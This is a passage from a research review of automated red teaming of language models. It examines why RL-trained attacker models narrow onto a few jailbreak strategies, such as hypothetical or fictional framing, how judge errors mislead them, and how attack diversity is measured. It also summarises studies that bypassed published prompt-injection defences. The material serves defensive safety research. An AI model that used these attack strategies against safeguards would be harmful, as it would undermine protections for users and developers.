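In the follow-up study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava ran three versions of the loop from the same seed to find what causes the narrowing. In the co-trained version, the target trained on successful attacks after every second pass, as in the earlier runs. The second version kept the target fixed. The third trained the target but halved the attacker's learning rate, which controls the size of its updates.

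| Reading | Fixed target | Co-trained | Half learning rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ADR after 12 passes | 0.496 | 0.891 | 0.995 |
| ADR after 24 passes | 0.519 | 0.552 | 0.705 |
| First pass with ADR below 0.75 | 10 | 16 | 19 |
| Successful attacks after 12 passes (%) | 61.1 | 50.0 | 16.3 |
| Successful attacks after 24 passes (%) | 67.3 | 83.7 | 53.4 |

The attacker facing a fixed target narrowed fastest, so narrowing doesn't require a changing target. By pass 24, the co-trained attacker had narrowed almost as much. Tava concludes that the target's updates delayed narrowing by about six passes but didn't prevent it.

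The gap at pass 12 is probably exaggerated, because the new co-trained run was unusually varied compared with the three co-trained runs from the first study, which had ADRs of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70. Against the average of all four co-trained runs, the difference is 0.27 instead of 0.40. If such results are roughly normally distributed, a single run would land as far from the average of four others as the fixed-target run did about 8% of the time by chance. The co-trained and fixed-target versions used identical settings up to the end of pass 2, yet their ADRs already differed by 0.16, so chance differences between runs are clearly large.

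The half learning rate appears to have preserved variety mostly by slowing the attacker down. After 12 passes its ADR was 0.995, but only 16% of its attacks succeeded. Tava also compared the runs at points where 40% to 50% of attacks worked. Average ADR there was 0.93 in the co-trained run, 0.75 at the half learning rate and 0.68 with a fixed target. Each average covers only one to four checkpoints, so the order is uncertain, but there is no sign that smaller updates gave a better trade-off between variety and success. A developer who compared the runs only after 12 passes could easily have concluded the opposite.

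Somewhat surprisingly, after 24 passes the attacker trained only against the fixed, untrained target was less successful against that target than the co-trained attacker was. It may have settled early on a pattern that wasn't the best available, in which case narrowing would reduce success as well as variety. With only one run of each kind, this is just a possibility.

The target's training was also weak. Each update used at most 64 successful attacks and took about a dozen small steps. At the end of the co-trained run, 57% to 65% of the attacks still worked on the current target, about the same as with the fixed target. The study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a target does learn to resist the approach the attacker uses most.

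### From the judge's verdict to the next batch

Tava considered six possible causes of narrowing: the target's training, the success edge, reward reinforcement, the random selection of attacks for each update, occasional very large updates, and measurement flaws.

The random selection had little effect, since the selected attacks were 98% to 101% as diverse as the full set of valid ones. Narrowing doesn't require very large updates. The attacker facing a fixed target had an extreme update in its second pass, but the attacker with the half learning rate had none and still lost about 30% of its spread. Tava leaves open whether large early updates made the other attackers narrow sooner. Part of the decline is a measurement effect, since adjusting for length raised the final ADR from 0.52 to 0.57 with a fixed target, from 0.55 to 0.68 with co-training, and from 0.71 to 0.84 at the half learning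 rate.

This leaves the steps between the judge's verdict and the next batch of attacks, and several findings point there.

#### Successful attacks are more alike

In all 72 updates of the three earlier runs, including the first, the successful attacks on a request were closer together on average than the full set of valid attacks on it. The average distance between successes was usually 70% to 93% of the average for the full set. An attacker that learns to imitate its successes is therefore imitating a narrower range of attacks than it currently writes. Tava notes that the 72 comparisons aren't independent, because they come from only three evolving attackers.

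The attacker narrows much less than this selection alone would cause. If its spread had shrunk by 20% in every pass, ADR would have dropped below 0.01 after 24 passes. ADR fell only to about 0.6, a drop of roughly 2% per pass. Each update moves the attacker only slightly towards its successes, and random sampling keeps adding variety, much as random moves separate the copies in a particle filter.

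#### Success runs in neighbourhoods

To test whether similar attacks tend to succeed together, Tava matched each new attack with the most similar attack on the same request from the previous pass. New attacks were more likely to succeed if their match had succeeded, by 13 to 14 percentage points in all three versions over passes 2 to 12 and by 10 to 14 points after that.

The advantage explains how training on particular attacks can favour a whole family of them. A success is evidence that similar attacks will also work, so the attacker gains by writing more like it. New attacks were 1.3 to 1.6 times as likely to land next to an earlier success as they would have been if successes and failures were equally likely neighbours.

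The advantage barely changed when the target trained between passes. In the co-trained run, it was 14.1 points right after a target update and 12.7 points otherwise. It also barely changed with a fixed target, where only the attacker changed between passes. The target's updates therefore did little or nothing to prevent attacks in the areas where they had just worked.

#### One pattern takes over

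Tava also tracked the most common four-word opening among the attacks. In the co-trained run, it accounted for 7% to 16% of attacks in passes 7 to 11 and 83% to 88% in the last four passes. With a fixed target, it accounted for 66% by pass 12. Attacks with this opening succeeded somewhat more often than the others, which still worked about half the time late in both runs.

The training credit changed as the opening spread. In passes 9 to 14 of the co-trained run, attacks with the common opening received positive credit on average. From pass 17, their average credit was close to zero, while other attacks received clearly negative credit. Group-relative scoring should produce this shift once one pattern dominates and usually works.

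In the co-trained run, attacks on different requests also became more alike, with their average distance falling from 0.232 to 0.136. An attack pattern that worked on some requests therefore spread to almost all of them, which is evidence against chance having narrowed the attacks on each request separately.

The broad strategies shifted too. An automated labeller sorted attacks into families, including hypothetical framing, where requests are presented as fiction or thought experiments. In the three earlier runs, hypothetical framing grew from 7–8% of all attacks in the first three updates to 74%, 62% and 41% in the last three. From the start, it was more common among successful attacks than among attacks overall.

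### Success edge or reinforcement?

In all three earlier runs, hypothetical framing ended up ahead of requests for another format, even though it made up only 11% to 18% of successes in the first update, compared with 54% to 70% for those requests. Reinforcement alone should have favored the attacks that were rewarded most at first, and chance alone is unlikely to have produced the same reversal three times, so hypothetical framing probably had a real advantage.

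That advantage may have come partly from the target's training. Most of the early successes were format requests, so most of the examples that taught the target to refuse were too. Against the fixed target, which never learned to resist format requests, the attacker's dominant family kept alternating between them and hypothetical framing. This is consistent with the target's training having pushed the attacker away from format requests, but the evidence comes from one run.

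The judge could be the source instead. One classifier decided whether each attack succeeded, and no person checked its verdicts. If it mistook crime stories for usable instructions, it would reward fiction more than the target's behaviour justified. Bullwinkel and colleagues used a different judge during training and also ended up with novels, which makes a quirk of one classifier a less likely explanation. But their attacker used the same base model as Tava's, Qwen2.5-14B, so a tendency toward fiction already present in that model could explain both results.

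The most direct evidence for reinforcement is mixed. If rewards make a family grow, a family that is overrepresented among the successes in one pass should make up a larger share of attacks in the next. Tava found almost no correlation between the two on individual requests in the three earlier runs (0.15, 0.09 and −0.01). Across whole families in the new runs, the correlations were 0.65, 0.49 and 0.30. With only 16 attacks per request in each pass, noise could easily hide a real effect in the earlier figures. A cleaner test would measure how likely the attacker is to write each of a fixed set of attacks before and after an update, but Tava didn't collect those probabilities.

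Early in training, chance successes could strongly influence how the attacker changed. In the first three updates of the earlier runs, groups in which only one of 16 attacks succeeded supplied 45% to 66% of all positive credit. By the last three updates, their share was 2% to 8%, but the attacks were still becoming more alike.

Changing the reward would best separate these explanations, but none of Tava's runs did that. The closest experiments add a reward for diversity. Casper and colleagues' attacker collapsed without one. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that a diversity term helped in one setting, but that the attacker had very little success when the term was added to the best configuration found without it. These results show that a competing incentive can change how an attacker trains, but not whether a reward for success alone amplifies small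 advantages.

The plan set before Tava's follow-up covered only the level of ADR after 12 passes and its trend from pass 3 to pass 12. All readings beyond pass 12 and all evidence about mechanisms are exploratory and not corrected for multiple comparisons. All distances also come from one embedding model. The overall decline is still well supported, because it appears in six runs and in the spread of a single opening, which doesn't depend on embeddings. The claim that a changing target delays narrowing has much weaker support, since it depends on a single run with a fixed target.

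### Attackers that kept more of their variety

The best evidence that a trained attacker can stay varied comes from self-play, in which attacker and target learn together. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains one model in both roles. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the target replies. The attacker earns a reward when the target answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, and another for preserving the request's original intent. In both roles, the model reasons before it writes, and the opponent can't see that reasoning.

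They compared this with an attacker trained alone against a fixed target, averaging the training curves over three runs. They also had GPT-4o sort the attacks into 35 tactics.

| Measure | Attacker trained alone | Self-play |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of attacks using the most common tactic | 86.3% | under 30% |
| Effective number of strategies | 1.9 | 4.6 |

Self-play attacks were also 17.8% more diverse by embedding distance. The attacker trained alone kept returning to disinformation campaigns even when the original requests were about something else, so a wide range of starting requests didn't prevent this narrowing.

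Different success rates complicate the comparison. The attacker trained alone kept a high success rate against its fixed target, whereas the self-play attacker's success rate fell as its target improved. Perez and colleagues' attackers and Tava's both tended to be more varied when they were less successful. Some of the advantage of self-play may therefore come from the attacker never having found a reliable pattern to settle on. Testing both attackers against the same unfamiliar target, at equal success rates, would help separate the effect of self-play from the effect of lower success.

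Training against a target that also learns wasn't enough by itself to keep attacks diverse, either. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning, self-play produced the least diverse attacks of the versions they compared. They conclude that the reasoning helps the attacker find different ways to transform a request. Planning privately may give the model more chances to vary its approach before choosing its wording.

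In Tava's results, too, an attacker narrows sooner against a fixed target, but co-training does not keep it varied in the long run. The strength of the target's training could explain why this differs from the self-play result. In self-play, the target kept learning, and the attacker's most-used methods stopped working. In Tava's co-trained runs, those methods mostly kept working, so the attacker had little incentive to return to the alternatives.

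This may also help explain why Bullwinkel and colleagues reported narrow attacks even when the target was also being trained. Their attacker had trained against a fixed target before co-training began, so it may have lost most of its alternative attacks by then. But they measured diversity only for attackers trained against a fixed target, so it isn't clear how much diversity co-training restored.

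Other self-play projects report varied attacks but give less evidence for them. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains the attacker, the target and the judge together. According to the paper, the attacker became 20% to 50% more effective while its output stayed highly diverse. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a group of targets and says that tougher targets forced it to find stronger and more diverse attacks. Training against targets with different weaknesses could plausibly keep more kinds of attack effective, but OpenAI's announcement gives only success rates and no measurement of diversity.

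## Whether a narrow attacker misses real failures

Comparisons between attackers show that a fully collapsed one misses real failures, sometimes a great many, but narrowing alone doesn't prove that an attacker is missing any. The evidence is weaker for attackers that narrow less, partly because it is hard to tell when two attacks exploit different weaknesses.

A failure mode can become a blind spot in three ways. The attacker may never try it, because its starting model rarely writes that kind of attack. The attacker may find it early and then abandon it as other attacks become more successful. Or the attack may work, but the judge mislabels the target's reply as harmless. A developer who keeps full logs can recover abandoned failures from earlier passes, and can also recover misjudged ones, which are logged under the wrong label. Failures that the attacker never tried are not in the logs,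 so only another source of attacks can reveal them.

### Attacks that still worked when the attacker dropped them

Tava's follow-up study gives the clearest evidence that an attacker can largely abandon attacks that work about half the time for ones that work slightly more often. In passes 19 to 24 of the co-trained run, 62% of attacks with the dominant opening succeeded, compared with 52% of the others. In the run with a fixed target, the figures were 60% and 47%. By the last four passes, the dominant opening accounted for 80% to 92% of attacks in these two runs.

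The attacker was still producing these attacks. If 15% of the 1,536 attacks in a pass lack the dominant opening and half of those work, each pass adds about 115 working examples to the logs. Anyone who read the logs would find them, at least until further training made them rarer.

It is also unclear how many separate weaknesses these attacks exploit. Tava grouped them by their first four words, but two attacks with different openings can use the same strategy. In the co-trained run, the opening was a poor guide to strategy. Late in training, the dominant opening was far more common than the leading strategy, hypothetical framing, which made up only 57% to 62% of attacks on the held-out requests. The records therefore show that the attacker abandoned attacks that worked, but not whether it abandoned whole failure modes. One way to find out would be to train a target to refuse the dominant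 pattern and then retry the other attacks. If they still worked, they would be exploiting a different weakness.

### How the judge's mistakes steer the attacker

The judge's mistakes do more damage in training than in a single test, because they affect what the attacker writes next. *ATTCK-R* (2026), whose attacker plans each message using the judge's feedback, compares its judge with human labels on 279 samples. The judge missed 18 of 122 real violations and flagged 15 of 157 harmless replies. These errors almost cancel out, so the judge's total of 119 violations is close to the human total of 122.

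A success rate based on this judge would look accurate, but it wouldn't show which violations the judge missed. The attacker could still discover every kind of violation if the 18 misses were spread evenly across them, but if the misses were all of one kind, that kind could be a complete blind spot.

Training can make such a blind spot harder to repair. Suppose translation attacks work 40% of the time, but the judge recognises only a quarter of the failures they cause. Role-play attacks work 20% of the time, and the judge recognises every failure. The recorded success rates are then 10% for translation and 20% for role-play. If an attacker starts with equal numbers of each and repeatedly refits to its recorded successes, only about one in a thousand of its attacks will be translation attacks after ten rounds. A better judge applied to the latest logs would find few of the failures the old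 judge missed, because the attacker has almost stopped writing translation attacks.

Group-relative training penalises individual attacks in the same way. If the judge misses one successful attack on a request but recognises others, the missed attack gets negative credit, as if it had failed.

Errors in the other direction train the attacker to produce attacks that don't work. Lee and colleagues saw this when they replaced their usual judge, Llama Guard, with a hate-speech classifier and trained an attacker against Llama-2-7b-chat. The attacker learned to write prompts that the target plainly refused. In four published examples, the classifier gave scores between 0.72 and 0.96 out of 1, while Llama Guard gave at most 0.02. The training method was meant to keep the attacker's prompts varied, so encouraging variety doesn't protect against a bad judge. Two other training methods had the same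 problem. Such prompts also make poor safety training data, because they teach the target to refuse what it already refuses.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that false successes are common. Human labellers checked 6,642 replies that an automated judge had marked as harmful. All were replies to harmful requests, and most were obtained through attacks. Four other judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip at separating the harmful replies from the harmless ones. The first judge had already removed the obvious refusals, so the result doesn't show that judges are nearly useless in general, but attacks can gain a lot from the borderline cases that remain. One method in the study makes up to 10,000 attempts at a single request. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, that many attempts would have a 63% chance of producing a false success.

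The study provides much less evidence about missed failures, because nobody labelled the replies that the first judge had passed. But one of its four judges was the HarmBench classifier, the only judge in Tava's runs. Some of the abandoned attacks that "still worked", and some of the attacks with the dominant opening, may therefore not have worked.

### Testing each attacker against the others

Lee and colleagues tested more directly whether narrow attackers miss failures. They collected 1,024 prompts from each of six attackers, all aimed at Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model. The attackers had no list of harmful requests, so each generated its own topics as well as its wording. The researchers trained six copies of the target, each to refuse a different attacker's prompts, and tried every attacker's prompts on every copy.

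An attacker trained without any reward for variety wrote almost the same prompt every time and succeeded against the original target in 98% of attempts. A more varied attacker, trained with a GFlowNet (a method designed to sample many different solutions) and then retrained on the best prompts it had found, succeeded in 85%. Training on the varied attacker's prompts protected the target against more attacks, though a developer comparing only success rates would prefer the narrow attacker. Copies of the target trained on the other five attackers' prompts, including the narrow one's, still failed on 81% to 92% of the varied attacker's prompts. The copy trained on the varied attacker's prompts failed on less than 4% of them and less than 2% of any other attacker's.

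Some results for one of the six copies exactly match the original target's and may be a mistake, but leaving that copy out doesn't change the range. The varied attacker's prompts also worked on the original target, so the original target already had those failures and the narrow attacker didn't report them.

This is good evidence that extreme collapse creates blind spots. It is weaker evidence about milder narrowing, because the attackers differed in training method as well as variety. The same classifier supplied both the reward and the final verdicts, so some of the successes may be false. Variety alone wasn't enough either, since an attacker with an added reward for novelty found no prompts that worked on this target.

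Even the varied attacker left failures undiscovered. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of training but periodically taught the target to refuse the prompts found so far, then restarted the attacker from its original model. A target trained on the earlier method's varied prompts still failed on 31.28% of the new attacker's prompts. In the reverse test, the failure rate was 0.07%. The 31.28% figure is more useful than the paper's reported gain of more than 400-fold, which is so large mainly because 0.07% is so small.

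Yun and colleagues also tested whether prompts collected by attacking one small model could protect others. They trained the small model and nine larger ones on each attacker's prompts, then tested every model on a mix of all the attackers' prompts. The small model's resistance rose to 87.7% with prompts from an attacker trained only to succeed, compared with 49.2% with prompts from an untrained attacker that had seen five examples. But on six of the nine larger models, the trained attacker's prompts gave less protection than the untrained attacker's, by 1 to 10 percentage points.

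### Targets trained against narrow attackers

If a narrow attacker leaves weaknesses unexplored, a target that trains against it should remain vulnerable to other attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues found something like this with their co-training method, AdvGRPO. They started all their targets from the same 7-billion-parameter model and tested them on four safety tests: HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests; WildJailbreak, which disguises harmful requests in ways modelled on real jailbreaks; DAN, a collection of jailbreaks shared online; and WildGuardTest. The table gives the percentage of prompts that produced harmful replies.

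| Target | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before co-training | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 |
| Self-play (Liu and colleagues) | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 22.0 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 |
| AdvGRPO, smaller attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 2.0 |
| AdvGRPO, larger attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 |

The target trained against the larger AdvGRPO attacker failed on 4.7% of HarmBench requests but on 24.0% of DAN prompts and 21.2% of WildJailbreak prompts. AdvGame, a rival method that trains both models on preferences between pairs of outputs, did equally well on HarmBench and much better on the other two. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that AdvGRPO's narrow attacks "may explain" the weakness on DAN.

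The original model's failure rates weaken part of this case. AdvGRPO cut failures on WildJailbreak by 75%, the same proportion as on HarmBench, so the high failure rate that remains on WildJailbreak mostly reflects how badly the original model did. DAN is the exception, where AdvGRPO cut failures by only 39%.

The link to narrow attacks is still a conjecture, and the comparison with AdvGame can't confirm it. AdvGame's whole training method differs from AdvGRPO's, and Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how varied AdvGame's attacks were. They also took the comparison figures from AdvGame's paper instead of rerunning the other methods.

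Two other results suggest that the attacker's strength matters too. Liu and colleagues' self-play, which kept its attacks varied, produced the weakest of the trained targets on all four tests. When Bullwinkel and colleagues began co-training with an untrained attacker, the target was less safe on average than when they began with one already trained against a fixed target. Over three runs of each version, its DAN failure rate was 29.4% with the untrained attacker, compared with 22.9% with the trained one. The trained attacker had probably already narrowed its range of attacks, but it was also much stronger, and a target learns little from attacks that don't work.

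### People and automated attackers on the same targets

Human testers provide another check on what automated attackers miss. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 29 prompt-injection scenarios. The human testers came from an online competition with more than 500 participants. The automated attacker was a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote earlier attempts, with up to 800 attempts per scenario.

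At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios, while the search succeeded in 20 (69%), so it missed nine failures that people found. But hundreds of contestants competed against a single run of the search, and Nasr and colleagues note that results varied a lot between runs. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Much of the human advantage probably came from having many people who each tried something different.

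The nine misses show that an attacker can look varied and still miss failures. The search tried many encodings, languages, formats and disguises, but Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategies among them. It also usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts, so letting the same run continue would probably not have found the rest. The misses aren't evidence of the narrowing seen in trained attackers, because this search didn't train an attacker on its successes and deliberately kept a varied stock of earlier attempts.

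Other comparisons favour automation. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found higher success rates for automated approaches on most of its challenges, though people sometimes did better on those that needed creative reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-Red also broke far more scenarios than human testers did. Higher overall success rates don't rule out blind spots, however, because they don't show whether people broke any scenarios that GPT-Red didn't.

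*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that people also often miss unnatural but highly effective inputs, which automated attacks with access to the model's internals can find. A list of the failures people have found in a target is therefore incomplete. These comparisons also can't show how many failures an attacker missed because it had narrowed, since none of them tested the same attacker before and after narrowing.

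### When narrowing matters

A narrow attacker is good enough for showing that a target is unsafe, because that takes only one working attack. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence can't count as robust if even one attack adapted to it succeeds. They bypassed 12 published defences, most with success rates above 90%, although most of the original tests had reported rates near zero. Against one of these defences, an attacker trained with GRPO succeeded on 98% of requests. The example they published from it was framed as a spy thriller, much like the attacks in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments.

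A single pattern can also expose many different harms. With eight attempts per request, Tava's untrained attacker broke 23% of the 26 held-out requests. After training, the attacker broke all 26 in each of the three versions of the loop, despite having narrowed. The narrower attacker therefore found far more of the kinds of harmful content the target will produce. It may have missed other ways of obtaining the same content, which matter once the developer tries to block the one it found.

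Narrow attacks also sometimes transfer well to new targets. The attacker that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained to send a single message succeeded on 69.1% to 77.5% of held-out requests against three models it had never attacked, almost as often as against its training target. The collapsed attacker that Lee and colleagues trained failed completely on nine of ten other models but succeeded 91% of the time on the tenth. Lee's attacker probably transferred less reliably because it repeated almost the same prompt, while Bullwinkel's repeated a framing and adapted it to each request.

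Narrowing becomes a serious problem when the developer draws conclusions from attacks that fail. Suppose that, at the end of Tava's co-trained run, a developer trained the target to refuse all attacks with the dominant opening, but no others. If the attacker kept writing the same mix of attacks, its success rate would fall from about 60% to about 8%. The target would look much safer, but attacks without that opening would still work half the time.

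The same problem affects risk estimates, release decisions and lists of weaknesses to fix. Safety training also needs variety, but the poor results from self-play suggest that variety can't make up for a weak attacker.

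## Measuring the variety of the attacks found

Developers who want to know whether an attacker's attacks have become less varied usually calculate a diversity score for them. No such score counts failure modes directly. Some scores compare words, while others compare embeddings or strategy labels, and a difference in any of these may or may not affect how the target responds. Because the scores compare different things, they often give conflicting results for the same set of attacks.

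### Words in common

Perez and colleagues measured repetition with self-BLEU, which is still in common use. For *m* attacks, it is

(1/*m*) Σ BLEU(*x*ᵢ, all the other attacks)

Self-BLEU applies BLEU, a machine-translation metric, to a set of attacks. For each attack, it calculates the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the other attacks, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and lowers the result for very short texts. The score tends to rise with the number of attacks, because each attack is compared with more texts, so scores are comparable only between sets of the same size. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), which has the attacker write from the viewpoint of different personas, uses 1 minus self-BLEU as its main diversity score to match earlier red-teaming work.

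Another option is to list the distinct three-word sequences in two attacks, *A* and *B*, and calculate

1 − |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

This distance is 0 if the attacks contain the same sequences and 1 if they share none. In Tava's follow-up study, it averaged 0.95 for attacks on the same request after the first pass and stayed within a few percent of that for all 24 passes. Meanwhile, the average embedding distance fell from 0.211 to 0.109 with co-training and to 0.108 with a fixed target. A single opening came to dominate both runs.

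The word-based measure hardly changed because a shared opening is a small part of an attack. Two 50-word attacks that share only a four-word opening have two of their 94 distinct three-word sequences in common, so their distance is still 0.98. Word overlap detects copied text well, but it stays low when an attacker repeats one trick in different words.

### Distances between embeddings

The mean embedding distance is the average of 1 − cos(*e*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ) over all pairs of attacks, where *e*ᵢ is the embedding of attack *i*. ADR expresses it relative to the untrained attacker.

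*CoFiBreak* tested what affects embedding similarity, using attacks on 50 harmful requests. The table gives the average pairwise similarity for one of the paper's two lists of strategies.

| What the two attacks share | Qwen3 encoder | OpenAI encoder |
|---|---:|---:|
| Request and strategy | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Request only | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Strategy only | 0.35 | 0.40 |

Changing the request affects similarity far more than changing the strategy does, so an average over attacks on many requests mostly measures the variety of topics. ADR avoids this by comparing only attacks on the same request, but it still responds weakly to strategy. If an attacker went from using a different strategy every time to using only one, these similarities imply that its ADR would fall only to about 0.8 (0.71 to 0.81 across both encoders and both lists). Such a switch might therefore not bring ADR down to Tava's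 threshold of 0.75. Tava used a different encoder, so the figures don't apply exactly, but its final ADRs of 0.5 to 0.6 suggest that attacks using the same strategy had also become more alike.

Length also affects the distance, and can raise or lower it. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, the untrained attacker's shortest pairs had an average distance of 0.24 to 0.26, and its longest pairs about 0.20. Beutel and colleagues, however, found that their attacker could easily raise its diversity by adding arbitrary text, so they penalised long attacks. Random padding probably pushes embeddings apart because it differs each time, whereas longer versions of the same story have more content in common.

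One way to control for length is to compare pieces of equal size. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) cut conversations between models into blocks of 16 tokens and repeatedly drew equal-sized samples from the early and late parts. Blocks this short would miss any attack tactic that depends on the whole message, so it is safer to compare whole attacks of similar length.

The near-duplicate rate, a simpler statistic, is the share of pairs whose similarity exceeds a cutoff, which Tava set at 0.95. It indicates how much of the budget went to near-copies, but paraphrases of one template can easily fall below the cutoff.

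### Effective numbers

The average distance between attacks can be the same for a few tight clusters as for an even spread. Suppose an attacker writes four copies of one attack and four copies of another, with a distance of 0.4 between the two. The average over all pairs is 0.23, the same as for eight different attacks that are each 0.23 from the others.

The Vendi score separates these cases. It starts from a table of the similarities between all *m* attacks, divides the table by *m*, and finds its eigenvalues λᵢ, which sum to one. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) gives the score as

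exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The Vendi score is 1 if all the texts are identical and *m* if they have nothing in common, and people often read it as the effective number of distinct texts. In the example, though, the eight different attacks score only 2.4 because their embeddings are all fairly similar. The two clusters score 1.6. The score depends on the encoder, so it is useful only for comparing sets embedded with the same encoder.

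The choice of encoder can change the result. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. An encoder trained on meaning gave nearly equal average distances, 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models. An encoder trained on writing style gave 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models. A developer who used only the first encoder would have concluded that the models' essays were as varied as the people's.

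Strategy labels allow a more direct count. If *p*ₖ is the share of attacks in family *k*, the effective number of families is

1 / Σ *p*ₖ²

This is the formula for effective sample size, with family shares in place of importance weights. If one of eight families contains 74% of the attacks and the other seven share the rest equally, the effective number is about 1.8. Another version, exp(−Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ), gives small families more influence and comes to 2.9 for the same mix. Effective numbers from different publications are therefore comparable only if the publications use the same version.

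Normalised entropy and the Gini–Simpson index change little when a rare family of attacks disappears. He, Mitra and colleagues (2026) report both in *ASPIRE*, a system that tests AI agents for prompt injection. If *p*ₖ is the share of attacks in family *k*, normalised entropy is −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ divided by its maximum, and the Gini–Simpson index is 1 − Σ *p*ₖ². They write that entropy heavily penalises missing rare categories, but it falls only slightly when the missing category was already rare. Suppose that one of eight families has 1% of the attacks and the others share the rest equally. If the rare family vanishes, normalised entropy falls from 0.95 to 0.94 and the Gini–Simpson index stays at 0.86. A count of families with at least one successful attack is more useful for finding blind spots, because it falls from eight to seven.

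Quality-diversity methods, which search for a varied collection of good solutions, use a similar count. They sort attacks into a grid called an archive, which might have risk categories on one axis and attack styles on the other, and report the share of cells that contain a successful attack. This score leaves out kinds of attack that the grid's designer didn't foresee, and a cell with one lucky success counts as much as a cell with a hundred successes. The score also rises with the number of attempts.

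*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) deals with two of these problems. It pools the failures found by all the methods compared, groups similar ones into clusters, and uses equal-sized samples of failures to count how many clusters each method reached. The clusters come from the data instead of a fixed grid, but failures that every method missed still have no cluster.

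### One set of attackers, different answers

Tava's first study shows how much the measures can differ. The table compares the three runs at the end of training. The last two rows cover only successful attacks, and the effective numbers are calculated from the published family shares.

| Measure | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ADR | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| ADR, matched for length | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
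| Near-duplicate pairs (%) | 21 | 19 | 13 |
| Largest family's share (%) | 79 | 63 | 32 |
| Effective number of families | 1.6 | 2.1 | 3.9 |

The runs are practically the same by ADR, but run 3 is more than twice as varied as run 1 by family. A developer who used only the family mix would have missed the narrowing in run 3, and one who used only ADR would have missed that run 1 depended almost entirely on one kind of story.

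The two measures can move in opposite directions. In one of these runs, the effective number of families across all attacks rose from 2.5 to 3.6 between the first and last updates, while the average distance between attacks on the same request in the same family fell from 0.208 to 0.130. The attacks were spread more evenly across families, but those within each family became more alike. If a target refuses one version of a story but accepts another, this loss of variety within a family could cause the search to miss a failure.

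The family labels aren't fully independent evidence either, because the labeller used the same encoder as ADR to match each attack to the nearest of seven short descriptions. It also gave only one label to attacks that combined several techniques.

Corrections for length are also unstable. Adjusting for length raised the follow-up's co-trained ADR from 0.55 to 0.68, but the 95% interval for the adjusted figure ran from 0.54 to 0.83. When the same attacker wrote a fresh set of attacks, the adjustment raised ADR only from 0.52 to 0.54. Most of the trained attacker's pairs were in the longest band, which left few shorter pairs to compare.

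### Goals, tactics and successes

Two attacks can differ in what they ask for or in how they ask for it. In an example from Beutel and colleagues, two requests for satirical articles about different harms have different goals but the same tactic. To measure tactics separately, they find the directions in the embedding space that the goals occupy, subtract the component along those directions from each attack's embedding, and compare what remains. The table gives their results for jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over three training runs for each trained attacker.

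| Attacker | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success rate (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained, with one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Rewarded for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96 |
| Curiosity baseline, rewarded for novelty | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69 |
| Multi-step, rewarded for overall variety | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86 |
| Multi-step, rewarded for varied style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79 |

The order of the last two attackers depends on the measure, though the gap in overall diversity is well within the variation between runs. The curiosity baseline scored about four times as high as the attacker rewarded only for success, but Beutel and colleagues found its attacks "fairly uniform to the human eye". The curiosity baseline was rewarded for differing from its earlier attacks, so it may have learned to satisfy a similarity score without changing much that a reader would notice.

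Giving an attacker a varied list of goals doesn't guarantee that its attacks will achieve them. The success rates above come from a general classifier for unsafe text. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether each attack had achieved its assigned goal, the attacker rewarded only for success scored 0%, and their own attackers scored between 3% and 15%. The attackers had mostly found ways to elicit some kind of unsafe text, whatever the goal was.

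A diversity score also depends on whether it covers all attacks or only the successful ones. The untrained attacker in the table was the most varied but almost never succeeded, so its variety revealed few failures. *PLAGUE* (2025), a framework for attacks that unfold over several messages, therefore measures diversity only for goals with at least two successful attacks. But it embeds the whole conversation, so differences in the target's replies also count as diversity. Restricting the score to successes can also distort comparisons over time. In one of Tava's runs, only 15 of the 96 training requests had two or more successes in the first pass, compared with 89 in the last, so the two averages cover different sets of requests.

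Counting distinct successes avoids some of these problems. He and colleagues count each combination of a harmful consequence, an injection method and a place where the injected text appears that succeeded in at least one test. When their system only followed up leads from an initial survey of the agent, 45.5% of its tests succeeded and it found 24 combinations. When it only explored, 40.0% succeeded, but it found 81 combinations. The full system found 96, with a success rate of 52.4%. These combinations aren't necessarily separate weaknesses, since one fix might block several, but judging the two partial versions by success rate alone would have favoured the one that found fewer.

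*CoFiBreak* counts distinct successful strategies using a different list from the one used in training. This is a useful precaution because an attacker can learn to spread its attacks across the labels it is rewarded for without otherwise making them more varied.

### Do the scores match human judgement or find failures?

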